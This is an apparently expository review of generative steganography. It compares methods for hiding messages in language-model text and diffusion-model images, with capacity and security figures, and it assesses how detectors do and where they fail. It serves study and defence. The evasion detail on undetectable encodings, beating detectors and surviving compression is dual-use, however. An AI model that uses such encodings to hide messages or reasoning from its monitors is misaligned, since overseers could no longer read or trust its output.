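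Yan and Murawaki's 2026 method returns to arithmetic coding's narrowing range but treats the whole message as one large integer. A 16-bit message might be the number 20,219 on a line from 0 to 65,536. This alone would slightly distort the token probabilities. For example, a token with probability 0.65 covers the line up to 42,598.4, which includes 42,599 whole numbers, slightly more than 65% of them. To correct this, the sender rotates the number around the current range before each token, by a random amount derived from the key, so that it can land anywhere in the range. The receiver knows the rotations and undoes them at the end.

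The table's second and third columns come from Yan and colleagues. N is the number of candidate tokens, H is the entropy and B is the number of bits in a block. The other columns show Yan and Murawaki's results from hiding 128 random bits with GPT-2. The zeros come from proofs. The entry for arithmetic coding's workload comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Probabilities unchanged? | Work per token grows with | Average divergence (bits per token) | Share of entropy used | Speed (bits per second) |
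|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding (2019) | No | N | 0.002 | 99.8% | 1,025 |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping (2021) | No | N log N | 0.0002 | 81.6% | 36 |
| Meteor (2021) | No | N | 0.04 | 72.0% | 950 |
| Meteor with reordering | No | 2^H × N | 0.04 | 82.1% | 25 |
| iMEC (2023) | Yes | 2^B × N | 0 | 71.4% | 27 |
| Discop (2023) | Yes | N | 0 | 39.3% | 218 |
| Discop with reordering | Yes | N log N | 0 | 95.2% | 44 |
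| SparSamp (2025) | Yes | 2^B | 0 | 96.8% | 1,268 |
| Rotated range coding (2026) | Yes | N | 0 | 100.0% | 1,555 |

Arithmetic coding already used almost all the entropy in 2019, so seven years of further work did not increase how much a text could hide. Later methods matched the model's probabilities exactly, at first with a large loss of capacity or speed and by 2025 with almost none. A sender would have little reason to prefer either of the last two methods, SparSamp and Yan and Murawaki's, because the differences between them are small. SparSamp was faster on both of the larger models that Yan and Murawaki tried, and their own method used slightly more of the entropy.

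Researchers disagree about one entry, the amount of computation SparSamp needs. Yan and colleagues list it as doubling with each extra bit in a block, while Wang and colleagues put it at a small constant, because two calculations are enough to count the surviving messages. The constant is more plausible, because Yan and Murawaki give 1,023 bits as the longest message in Wang's published data, and a computation that doubled a thousand times would never finish.

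### Hiding one text in another of the same length

All the methods so far hide bits. Calgacus, which Norelli and Bronstein presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has no bits in it at all. It is the method behind the boar recipe that conceals an attack on Julius Caesar. At each point in the secret text, the sender asks the model to list all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and notes where the actual token comes in that list. The sender then gives the model a different prompt and generates a new text, taking from each list the token at the position noted. The attack on Caesar and the recipe begin like this:

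| Secret text | The | current | government | has | repeatedly | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 69 | 77 | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Visible text | How | lovely | served | with | sweet | roasted |

The receiver, who knows the second prompt, reads the ranks off the recipe and uses them to regenerate the attack. The two texts have the same number of tokens because each rank produces exactly one token in each text. The visible text usually makes sense because a good model predicts most of the secret text well, so most ranks are low, and low ranks correspond to likely words in the new context too.

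That dependence on predictable text sets Calgacus apart from the distribution-preserving methods. Those methods need a message that looks random, so they work equally well for any message once the sender has encrypted it. With Calgacus, a random-looking message makes the output incoherent. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of 32 random-looking characters in the boar recipe, the recipe came out as "The recipe written from deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages years long lost". Encrypting the secret first would have much the same effect, so the prompt has to serve as the encryption key. In a May 2026 post to a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter remarked that the whole procedure could equally well be considered encryption.

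The other difference is statistical. As the "Caesar" example showed, the ranks come from the secret text, so they do not depend on how confident the model is at each point in the visible one. Norelli and Bronstein tested how much this matters using 1,000 Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens. They picked three posts, one of average probability according to the model, one unusually probable and one unusually improbable, and hid each of them in 100 new texts. All the new texts fell within the real posts' range of probabilities, but that range is very wide, since people post both clichés and near-nonsense. On average, the new texts were also less probable than the posts they concealed, so anyone who saw both could usually identify the original by checking which one a model assigned the higher probability.

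Hiding a message in a text of equal length, which Norelli and Bronstein present as their method's contribution to the field, is a smaller advance in capacity than it sounds. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used arithmetic coding twice, first to compress an English message with GPT-2 and then to turn the compressed bits into a new text. Because the same model did both, the two texts were roughly the same length. In one example they hid a warning that "Eve is not who she says she is" in the continuation of an article about Kim Jong Il. A sender can also compress a message this way before using any of the distribution-preserving methods, and the method's guarantee still holds. Calgacus adds exact equality and a procedure simple enough to describe in three sentences.

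In *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another method that works with ranks. It hid about three times as much text as Discop, Meteor or adaptive dynamic grouping, but part of that gain also comes from compression. They compressed their own messages with a language model and used a simpler compression for the older methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the hiding technique.

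Jiang and colleagues' method can also hide more bits in a word than the entropy allows. When the model seems uncertain enough about the next word, the sender chooses among its eight most likely words with equal probability and so hides three bits, although the entropy of those eight may be as low as 1.8 bits. The divergence can then reach 1.2 bits at a single word, even without counting the effect of excluding less likely words. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the method secure.

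### How much fits

The better a model predicts text, the less room it leaves for a hidden message. Yan and Murawaki repeated their tests on three models, each larger and newer than the last, with every token in the vocabulary available.

| Model | Entropy (bits per token) | Tokens needed for 128 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5.9 | 22 |
| OPT-1.3b (2022) | 4.7 | 27 |
| Llama-2-7b (2023) | 3.5 | 36 |

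These are raw models, and the alignment tuning that produces a chat assistant reduces the entropy further. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap between two newer models. With Discop, a hidden news item was 5.4% as long as the visible text on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3.4% as long on a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They attribute the difference to the second model's lower entropy, which they call a problem for every method that relies on the model's probabilities.

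In practice, how the sender prepares the message matters more than which of the best schemes they choose. A 100-character note in the usual 8-bit encoding is 800 bits, which would take about 230 tokens of Llama-2 text to hide. The note itself is only about 21 tokens long, and a sender who first compresses it with the same model needs roughly that many tokens of visible text. Text still offers little room for hidden data because, as Yan and colleagues point out, a token carries far more of the meaning than a single pixel does in a picture, so the sender has much less freedom to vary it.

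### Why decoding fails so easily

Most of these schemes require the sender and receiver to use the same model, prompt and settings, because the receiver has to reproduce the exact probabilities the sender saw at every word. Yan and colleagues expect this requirement to become less realistic as models grow. Such methods can't use the strongest commercial models, because their owners don't release the model files and often give customers only the finished text.

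Ways around this usually have drawbacks. Yan and colleagues describe a 2024 scheme for commercial services in which sender and receiver agree on sets of keywords, and the message determines which of them the model must include in its text. The scheme doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but steering the content with keywords doesn't guarantee that the text follows the model's normal probabilities. Yan and colleagues also describe a few methods in which only the sender needs the model.

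*A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) leaves an existing text unchanged and instead retrains a small model to extract the message from it. An observer who sees only the text has no trace of the message to find. But the secret is in the retrained model, which the sender has to get to the receiver.

Even when both sides use identical models, the receiver may divide the text into tokens differently from the sender. A model can write "helpful" as a single token or as "help" followed by "ful", which look the same on the page. The receiver's software splits the word by a fixed rule. If it returns one token where the sender used two, the receiver consults the wrong list of candidates, and the rest of the decoded message may be nonsense. Wang and colleagues say that SparSamp can at least detect this ambiguity before it extracts a block. Jiang and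 colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by passing the tokens directly to the receiver, which no website or messaging app would do.

Yan and colleagues compare six remedies and find none that guarantees correct decoding and keeps the model's probabilities unchanged while also needing little computation. The simplest remove every token that might cause confusion, which changes the probabilities. SyncPool, from 2025, keeps them exact by pooling tokens when one is the start of another, such as "help" and "helpful". The message determines only which pool is used, and a random number shared by both sides determines the token within it. Decoding is then always correct, but the choice within a pool cannot carry any of the message. If the sender uses the full vocabulary, the capacity drops to zero. ReTokSync, from 2026, makes corrections only when an ambiguity occurs, so it loses less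 capacity but does not catch every error.

The sender's and receiver's computers may also calculate slightly different probabilities from the same model. A model computes its probabilities through billions of multiplications and additions, and different graphics processors may round the results differently or add them in a different order. A chatbot user wouldn't notice such a small difference, but in steganography it can push a number across the boundary between two words, so that the receiver reads the wrong bits. Calgacus uses the ranks of candidate words rather than their probabilities, but two nearly tied candidates can still swap ranks, and Norelli and Bronstein say that both parties must obtain identical results from the model. The problem is worse with hosted services. Yan and colleagues cite research by Berk Atil and colleagues showing that the probabilities can change between runs,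 even with the same model and prompt.

Even errors this rare matter, because a single one often ruins the message. If the receiver misreads one token in a thousand, and any misreading ruins the message, a text of 73 tokens fails about 7% of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Methods that treat the message as a single block are especially vulnerable to these errors. With rotated range coding, the receiver recovers either the whole message or nothing, and the two parties must also agree on the message's length beforehand.

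Another practical problem is that the text can break off mid-sentence. One of Yan and Murawaki's examples, from Llama-2, ends "and just see where my curiosity takes me. The first thing". Their security proof doesn't cover this problem. It shows that each word follows the model's probabilities, then compares the stegotext with ordinary model output cut to a matching length. In the experiments, the samples without hidden messages break off just as abruptly. A sender who wants a natural ending has to continue the text after the hidden message ends, while still letting the receiver tell where the message stopped.

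Most of these schemes assume that the text arrives unchanged. If someone corrects a typo, or a website replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones, the receiver's model bases all its later predictions on different text. The receiver can usually decode everything before the change but little after it, or nothing if the method encodes the whole message as one block. Deliberately rewriting the text to destroy a hidden message has the same effect.

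Yan and colleagues describe several ways researchers have tried to make the messages more robust. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits that let the receiver repair mistakes, but those bits leave less room for the message. Other methods use a sliding window, so that each prediction depends only on the most recent text and the receiver can recover once an edit has left the window. But a model that sees only recent text assigns different probabilities from one that has read the whole text. The stegotext therefore no longer matches the model's ordinary output, and the security proof depended entirely on that match.

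## Hidden messages in generated images

A photograph gives a sender hundreds of thousands of choices in which to hide a message, compared with perhaps 200 in a hotel review. People hid messages in photographs long before software could generate convincing pictures.

### Changing the pixels of a photograph

A computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Each number has eight binary digits, and changing the last one turns 200 into 201, for example, a difference nobody can see. The oldest digital method, least-significant-bit embedding, overwrites these last digits with the message. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 last digits, enough for about 98,000 characters of plain text. According to Scientific American, the Russian spies whom the FBI arrested near New York in 2010 hid messages in the pixels of pictures on public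 websites.

The simple version fails for the same reason as a forced 50/50 choice between "friendly" and "helpful". Overwriting the last binary digit can only turn 200 into 201 or 201 into 200, so the values form fixed pairs. Suppose a photograph contains 600 values of 200 and 400 of 201. Encrypted bits are half 0s and half 1s, so after embedding there will be about 500 of each. Ordinary photographs don't have 128 evenly matched pairs, so an observer can detect the message by counting the values. A single picture also gives the observer far more than a thousand values at once, while a reviewer might need months to supply a thousand word choices.

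Later methods changed fewer pixels and put the changes where the picture was already noisy, such as in gravel or hair rather than clear sky. In response, researchers built detectors that predict each pixel from its neighbours, subtract the prediction and examine the noise left over. Neural networks now learn which patterns in that noise indicate a hidden message.

*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such detectors against twelve recent hiding methods, most of which use a neural network to spread a message across an existing picture. One of the best methods, DeepMIH, hid an entire second picture while changing the average colour value by only about 1.3 on the 255-point scale. The two best detectors still scored above 0.99 against it, on a scale where 1 means no missed messages and no false alarms. Detection took about 1.5 milliseconds per picture.

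Those scores depend on training the detector on the method it is meant to detect. A detector called StegNet scored 0.98 on the method it was trained on but 0.06 on DeepMIH, which was not in its training data. Its score on one older method also fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when Sun and colleagues switched to a different photo collection. A platform rarely knows which method a sender uses, so the low scores are more realistic.

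An observer who finds the original of an altered picture doesn't need a detector, just as with an altered article. The University of Florida's *Hiding in Plain Sight* points out this weakness.

### A message in the starting noise

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which are trained to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. The open-weight Stable Diffusion models, which researchers in this field use most, start with 16,384 random numbers arranged in a 64 × 64 grid four layers deep. Each number is drawn from the standard bell curve, so it is usually between −2 and 2 and equally likely to be positive or negative. The model refines these numbers over about 20 to 50 steps, guided by the user's prompt, and a second network, the decoder, expands the result into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. With the settings usually used for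 hiding messages, only the starting numbers are random, so the same numbers and prompt always give the same picture.

The sender can therefore hide a message by choosing the noise. *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest scheme, in which a 0 makes a number in the noise negative and a 1 makes it positive, while the number's size stays random. Because the message is encrypted, the numbers still follow the bell curve exactly. This is another coupling, and an unusually convenient one, because each number's sign has exactly one bit of entropy. The model could have produced the resulting picture anyway, and there is no unaltered original for an observer to find.

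### Getting the noise back

The receiver has to work backwards from the picture to the noise. An encoder network first compresses the picture into 16,384 numbers, and then the receiver runs the refining steps in reverse. In the scheme described in *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025), the receiver needs the same model, prompt, settings and key as the sender, as with text, and also a count of the messages sent so far.

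Errors arise at every stage. The encoder does not exactly undo the decoder, and the reversed steps are only approximations. Saving the picture rounds its colours to whole numbers, and the networks' arithmetic adds more rounding. Any compression on the way makes these errors worse. But an error in one noise value does not garble everything after it, as a misread token does in text, so the sender can guard against errors by repeating each bit.

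Bauer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeated each bit six times. They also skipped every noise value between −0.3 and 0.3, because a small error could push it across zero. About 76.4% of values on the bell curve fall outside that band, which leaves 12,520 usable values, or 2,087 bits at six values each. The receiver uses 40 of those bits to check whether the message arrived intact. The remaining 2,047 are enough for 255 characters of plain text.

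The sender and receiver both generate the same starting noise from the key. To send a 1, the sender leaves six of the values alone, and to send a 0, reverses their signs. Here is how a 0 might travel, with made-up noise values:

| Shared noise | Sender's value | Receiver's estimate | Shared noise × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.20 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.42 |
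| −2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | −3.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.72 |
| **Sum** | | | **−6.27** |

The receiver uses the estimates to judge whether the sender more likely reversed the signs or left them alone. If the errors follow a bell curve, this depends only on the sum in the last column. A negative sum means that the signs were more likely reversed, so the receiver reads a 0. An error changed the sign of the fifth value, but the other five outweigh it. Large values count for more because an error is less likely to flip their signs.

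Reversing shared random signs avoids a detectable pattern that setting the signs directly would create. If the sender made all six copies of a 0 negative and all six copies of a 1 positive, the number of positive values among those used would always be a multiple of six, and an observer could check for that.

Bauer and colleagues report an average of 2,087 bits received per picture, counting lost messages as zero. That is the scheme's full capacity, which implies that all ten trial messages at this setting arrived. In a larger test of 100 pictures saved as PNG, which loses no image data, 91.5% of the messages arrived whole, so about 1,910 bits per picture is a fairer average. They also trained four detectors on 10,000 pictures with messages and 10,000 without. The detectors were right between 49.7% and 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

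Li and colleagues instead put one bit in every noise value and had the receiver do more computation. The receiver adjusts the encoder's estimate about a hundred times so that the decoder's output matches the received picture as closely as possible. This recovered 98.5% of the bits from a PNG file, leaving about 240 wrong bits in every picture, so the sender still needs an error-correcting code. If the errors fall at random, information theory limits the usable message to about 14,600 bits, and practical codes achieve somewhat less.

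| Scheme | Model | Hidden bits per picture | Recovery | Detector accuracy (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues (2025) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2,087, after repetition | 91.5% of whole messages (PNG) | 50–51% |
| Hu and colleagues (2024), as tested in 2025 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384, before error correction | 97.5% of bits | 52% on one picture, 66–70% on batches of 100 |
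| Li and colleagues (2026) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16,384, before error correction | 98.5% of bits (PNG) | No test, only a proof |

### Looking for messages in the noise

The observer can recover the noise the same way the receiver does. Without the key, he can't read the message, but he can check whether the noise looks the way it should.

Bauer and colleagues broke an earlier scheme by Kim and colleagues this way. That scheme replaced the noise with a few fixed values, such as 0 and ±√2. The pictures looked fine, and detectors that examined only the pictures found nothing. But the recovered noise clustered around the fixed values, and a simple classifier trained on 400 examples perfectly separated pictures with messages from pictures without them. The result shows that picture quality is not evidence of security, although many papers in the field had argued that a scheme was safe because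 its pictures were good.

The scheme by Hu and colleagues in the table has a subtler flaw. It scrambles the message with a secret rotation, so each noise value looks normal on its own. Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, examined all 16,384 values together, as the coordinates of a single point. The point's distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For ordinary noise, this distance varies slightly around 128. For a message made only of +1s and −1s, it is always exactly 128, even after the rotation.

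Recovering the noise from a picture blurs the difference almost completely. The measured variance was 5.50 for ordinary pictures and 4.91 for those with messages, so a test on a single picture was wrong 48.4% of the time. The error fell to 34% on batches of 100 pictures from the same source, and to 30% when the model used more refining steps and the noise was easier to recover. The observer did not need the prompt for these tests. As with the 60/40 word choices, a distortion too small to detect in one item can be detected across many.

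Levecque and colleagues also published a fix, in which the sender draws a random distance from the correct distribution and rescales the noise to match. The test then does no better than chance. The schemes of Bauer and Li never had this flaw, because they leave the size of each value random.

### Compression and resizing

Most people never see the exact file that someone uploaded. Platforms often shrink pictures and save them again as JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail to save space. Least-significant-bit embedding cannot survive this at all. In tests by Bauer and colleagues, it recovered every message from a PNG and none from a JPEG. A message in the starting noise affects the whole composition of the picture, so it lasts better:

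| Change to the picture | Bits correct | Whole messages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 100 | 99.9% | 76% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 98.9% | 40% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 96.6% | 17% |
| Shrunk to 256 × 256 | 99.2% | 50% |
| Enlarged to 768 × 768 | 99.8% | 83% |
| Cropped to 509 × 509 | 98.1% | 3% |

Most papers report the figure in the middle column, which makes their results look better than they are. At JPEG quality 75, an average of 23 bits out of 2,087 are wrong, and 40% of messages arrive whole. If the errors were spread evenly, almost none would, so the errors must be concentrated in certain pictures. A sender can't easily tell in advance what a platform will do to a particular picture. Cropping three pixels does more damage than heavy compression, probably because each noise value belongs to a fixed 8 × 8 block of the picture and cropping shifts the blocks.

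JPEG compression at quality 50 cuts the share of correct bits in Li and colleagues' scheme to 88.2%. On the same assumption of random errors, this lowers the limit on a usable message from about 14,600 bits to about 7,800. *CIF* (2025) reports a better figure, an average accuracy above 96% across a range of distortions, but this also measures correct bits rather than whole messages.

The only test here on real platforms used altered photographs. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten pictures made with DeepMIH to each of three sites, then downloaded them. X and Instagram added no further compression, and the hidden pictures could be recovered reliably. Facebook's compression destroyed the hidden pictures every time. Ten uploads per site is a small sample, and sites change their processing without notice. Compression is also an incomplete defence, since a sender can preserve part of the hidden picture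 by training the hiding network on an imitation of a site's compression. For Facebook, this raised the similarity between the hidden picture and the recovered one from 0.11 to 0.68, where 1 means identical.

### How much fits in a picture and in a text

Wang and colleagues also tested SparSamp, their method for text, on pictures, so the two can be compared fairly directly. With the language model Llama-3, it hid 2.66 bits per token, so a 200-token review could carry 532 bits, or 66 characters. It would take about four such reviews to carry the 2,087 bits in one of Bauer's pictures. Text also needs some protection against ambiguous tokens, such as SyncPool. With SyncPool, and with the model restricted to its more likely words, Llama-3's rate fell to 0.70 bits per token, or 140 bits per review.

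A picture can hold much more if the sender hides the message in the pixels. Some diffusion models generate pixels directly, and the sender can let the message guide the random choice of each colour value in the last step. SparSamp hid 2.33 bits per value this way. At that rate, a picture of 256 × 256 pixels would carry about 57 kilobytes, as much as 170,000 tokens of Llama-3 text could hide. But the receiver needs every colour value exactly as the sender chose it. *PSyDUCK* (2025) describes an earlier method of this type, StegaDDPM, as high in capacity but very sensitive to any loss of image quality. With Pulsar, another such method, 23% of the bits were wrong before error correction. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) likewise favours pixels for channels that leave files untouched and starting noise for all others.

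Text can carry a longer hidden message relative to its file size. The 66 hidden characters are about 7% of the review's length, while Bauer's message is 0.03% of the uncompressed picture. Text also usually reaches the reader as the sender typed it, apart from small changes such as curly quotation marks, whereas a site may recompress every picture it receives. Hidden messages are about equally hard to detect in text and pictures. Three detectors that Wang and colleagues trained on SparSamp's texts were wrong about half the time, as were Bauer's on pictures.

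### Is a generated picture safer than a photograph?

A sender can match an image generator's output distribution exactly, which nobody can do for a camera's. This is a larger advantage of generated images than the one usually cited, which is that they leave no original to compare with. A sender who takes a new photograph and deletes the unaltered file has that same protection.

The drawback is that the picture may be recognisable as machine-made. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the best detectors caught every picture made with CRoSS, a method that uses Stable Diffusion. Bauer's detectors did no better than chance on pictures from the same family of models. Bauer used other generated pictures as the message-free examples, while Sun and colleagues used photographs. Sun and colleagues' detectors may therefore have learned only to recognise a diffusion model's work, whether or not it contained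 a message.

In practice, recognising generated pictures is harder than that result suggests. JPEG compression, which damages hidden messages, also makes it harder to tell that a picture was generated. In *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the accuracy of five detectors ranged from 73% to 93% at the lightest compression and from 65% to 90% at the heaviest. In *TextRich* (2026), compression caused one leading detector to miss almost all pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. *Déjà VAE* (2026) finds that a widely used benchmark overstates how well such detectors work outside the laboratory, and *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) raises the same doubt about tests that leave out compression, screenshots and photographs of screens.

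Watermarks are a separate way to identify AI-made pictures. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. The tool checks for content made with AI tools from Google or its partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers four companies, and a clean result does not prove that a person made the picture (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). An open-weight model run on a private computer does not have to add a watermark. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) also found that Google's detector had flagged five apparently real pictures shared by politicians, and Google then updated the tool.

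As with text, being flagged as AI-made matters only where AI-made content is rare. A generated picture is probably the safer choice on a site full of AI art, but probably not in a family album or a news photographer's feed, even if no detector can find the hidden message.

The three schemes in the table use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. These models all date from 2022, so their output may stand out even among other AI pictures. A newer open-weight model might work as well, but a commercial generator that returns only a finished picture will not, because the sender can't choose its starting noise.

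## What detectors of hidden text can and cannot find

A detector of hidden text gives each text a score, and its user flags those above a chosen threshold. In Yan and colleagues' version of the task, the observer sees one text at a time and has neither the secret message nor an unaltered original to compare it with. The observer can miss a stegotext or flag an innocent text, and changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

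Take the sender who writes "friendly" half the time where ordinary writers use it 60% of the time, and an observer who counts 100 such choices. If he flags everyone who uses the word fewer than 55 times, he catches 82% of senders and wrongly flags 13% of ordinary writers. To wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary writers, he has to lower the cutoff to 49, which catches just 38% of senders. Most studies report only accuracy, the share of texts that the detector classifies correctly, on equal numbers of clean texts and stegotexts, so guessing scores 50%. The observer scores 84% with his first cutoff, but that figure doesn't show how few senders he catches with the stricter one.

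### Hidden messages and machine-written text

Schools and publishers use software to judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Detecting hidden messages is a different task, because the clean text and the stegotext may come from the same model. If a chatbot writes one ordinary hotel review and another that contains a hidden message, an AI-text detector should flag both.

*Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2021), which introduced adaptive dynamic grouping, distinguishes the gap between human writing and the model's ordinary output from the gap between that output and stegotexts. A detector might exploit either gap, but only the second comes from hiding a message, and distribution-preserving methods close it completely.

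What an experiment measures therefore depends on its clean examples. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers usually use human-written sentences as cover texts, and make the stegotexts by having a language model continue the opening words of those sentences. A detector can then do well just by recognising the model's style.

Recognising a model's style is unreliable too. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) cites other studies in which one detector wrongly attributed up to 8% of genuine abstracts to AI, and another, Binoculars, scored at least 0.88 on text from several models but only 0.55 on text from Claude, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Such tools also do worse on short texts, and they detect text from older and smaller models more easily than text from newer ones. Geng and Poibeau add that people edit, translate and rephrase with AI, so it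 is often unclear what should count as AI-written. Steganalysis doesn't have this problem, because a text either carries a hidden message or doesn't.

### Kinds of detector

The earliest detectors used measurements that researchers chose by hand, such as how often a text used particular synonyms. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how these measurements became too crude as generated stegotexts improved. Researchers then turned to neural networks, which learn the relevant patterns from labelled examples. Convolutional networks scan short runs of words for odd phrases, while recurrent networks process the text in order and pick up words that don't follow well from the earlier ones. Graph networks link related words or sentences, and sometimes all the posts of one social-media user. To build most of the recent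 detectors, researchers took BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, and trained it further on clean texts and stegotexts.

A likelihood test instead uses a language model to calculate how probable a text is. An observer without the sender's model and prompt can't compare ordinary sampling with the suspected scheme word by word, so he usually measures perplexity. Perplexity expresses a text's average unpredictability as a number of equally likely words. It exposed some older schemes. In one set of film reviews, human sentences had an average perplexity of 254, while Huffman-coded stegotexts were suspiciously predictable, with an average of 119.

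Newer schemes pass this test easily. Yan and Murawaki report in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* that their Llama-2 stegotexts had a median perplexity of 75.2, against 75.0 for the model's ordinary output. Jiang and colleagues found average perplexities between 5.5 and 5.8 for their stegotexts on Qwen2.5-7B, against 5.6 for ordinary output. They took this as a sign of security, which doesn't follow, because two sets of texts can have the same average perplexity and still differ in which words they use.

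The film-review figures come from Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), who used large language models as detectors in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*. They took 10,000 human sentences from each of three collections (tweets, film reviews and news) and generated matching sets of stegotexts with GPT-2, using Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping. They then fine-tuned two existing models, Llama and Bloomz, which means they trained them further for a particular task, in this case to state whether a sentence carried a message. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, but the number adjusted in fine-tuning was less than 0.1% of that, and the training fitted on a single graphics card.

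Earlier detectors scored below 75% on arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping, and the fine-tuned models beat them by a wide margin. When a version trained on a mixture of collections was tested on a new one, in most cases it also beat older detectors that had been trained on that collection. This is the strongest result for text-only detection of these two schemes, but the texts without hidden messages were written by humans, while those with hidden messages were generated by GPT-2.

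A rough calculation shows how much of the success could have come from the hidden messages. If the total divergence between two sources is D bits, no detector can be more accurate than

½ + ½ √(D × ln 2 / 2).

Yan and Murawaki measured a distortion of 0.002 bits per token for arithmetic coding on GPT-2. An average film-review stegotext has 26 tokens, so its total distortion is about 0.05 bits, which limits a detector's accuracy to about 57%. The limit for adaptive dynamic grouping is about 52%. Bai and colleagues used their own copies of GPT-2, so their distortion may have been larger, but it would have to be at least 14 times larger for arithmetic coding to allow an accuracy of 75%. Their detectors must mostly have recognised GPT-2's writing. Bai and colleagues in effect agree, since they attribute the detectors' success to the models' ability to judge whether a sentence is fluent and makes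 sense. GPT-2 often wrote sentences that failed on these points, but current models rarely do, so this clue is probably much less useful today.

### Tests on recent schemes

Two recent experiments avoid this problem by taking the clean texts from the same model as the stegotexts.

| Scheme | Model that wrote the texts | Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated range coding | GPT-2, OPT-1.3b, Llama-2-7b | BERT and two versions of RoBERTa | 47.7–52.6% |
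| SparSamp | The same three | The same three | 47.6–51.8% |
| Rotated range coding | The same three | Three people | 46.6–50.6% |
| RTMStega | Qwen2.5-7B | TS-FCN | 48.6–49.2% |
| RTMStega | Qwen2.5-7B | LSTMATT | 54.3–55.1% |
| RTMStega | Qwen2.5-7B | BiLSTMDENSE | 55.9–57.2% |

For the top two rows, Yan and Murawaki generated 5,000 pairs of texts with each model. The two texts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the detectors could not use length as a clue. Yan and Murawaki used 60% of the data to train BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and 20% to test them. All the scores are within the range that guessing would produce on a test of about 1,000 texts.

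The three people read 250 stegotexts and 250 ordinary texts for each model, and judged whether each was machine-made and hid a message. They were right 47.8% of the time on GPT-2's texts, 46.6% on OPT's and 50.6% on Llama-2's. On Llama-2's texts, they flagged 52% of the stegotexts and 51% of the ordinary ones. People often recognize a poorly made stegotext by its bad writing, but the ordinary texts in this test were just as badly written.

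To test their rank-based method, RTMStega, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 clean texts and 1,000 stegotexts, trained three neural detectors on 60% of them, and repeated the process five times. TS-FCN did no better than guessing, but BiLSTMDENSE was right about 56% to 57% of the time on all three kinds of secret message, and LSTMATT was right more than 54% of the time on each. Guessing on a test set of 400 texts typically scores within about 2.5 points of 50%, so 57% is hard to attribute to luck. Jiang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the detectors did no better than guessing.

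A detector designed around how RTMStega works should do much better. Wherever the method hides three bits, it picks one of the model's eight most likely words. If ordinary sampling would pick a word outside those eight one time in ten at such points, the chance that it never does so at 50 of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An observer with the model and a good guess at the prompt could check for this pattern directly, without training a detector. The three neural detectors had to learn any such pattern from only 1,200 training texts, without access to the model's probabilities.

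Norelli and Bronstein relied on their comparison of Calgacus stegotexts with Reddit posts. On average, the stegotexts were less probable than the texts they hid. This seems odd, because a stegotext and its hidden text use the same ranks in the same order.

This happens because the same rank can have very different probabilities at different points in a text. Suppose the secret text contains an almost certain word, the model's first choice with a probability of 0.95, and a word at an open point, where many words could follow, that is the model's fifth choice with a probability of 0.05. Together the two words have a probability of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. In the stegotext, the first choice may fall at an open point, where its probability might be only 0.10, and the fifth at a nearly certain point, where its probability is perhaps 0.002. Together these two words have a probability of 0.0002,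 about 240 times lower.

Norelli and Bronstein illustrated this with a 1,300-token article from *The Economist* and a stegotext that hid it. The tokens the model ranked first had lower probabilities in the stegotext than in the article, and they accounted for most of the overall drop in probability. The drop also appeared when the texts were scored with a different model, Phi-3, so an observer doesn't need the sender's model to see it.

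However, he needs the secret text for comparison, and he normally never sees it. With some prompts, the stegotext was also about as probable as the original. Checking only the words that the model considers almost certain would be a better test than measuring the text's total probability. When the model gives a word a 95% probability, ordinary output uses that word 95% of the time, but Calgacus would use it only about 40% of the time when hiding the *Economist* article. Over ten such words, ordinary output would depart from the model's prediction 0.5 times on average, and the stegotext about six times. Calgacus is therefore probably much easier to detect than the Reddit comparison suggests.

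### Looking inside the model

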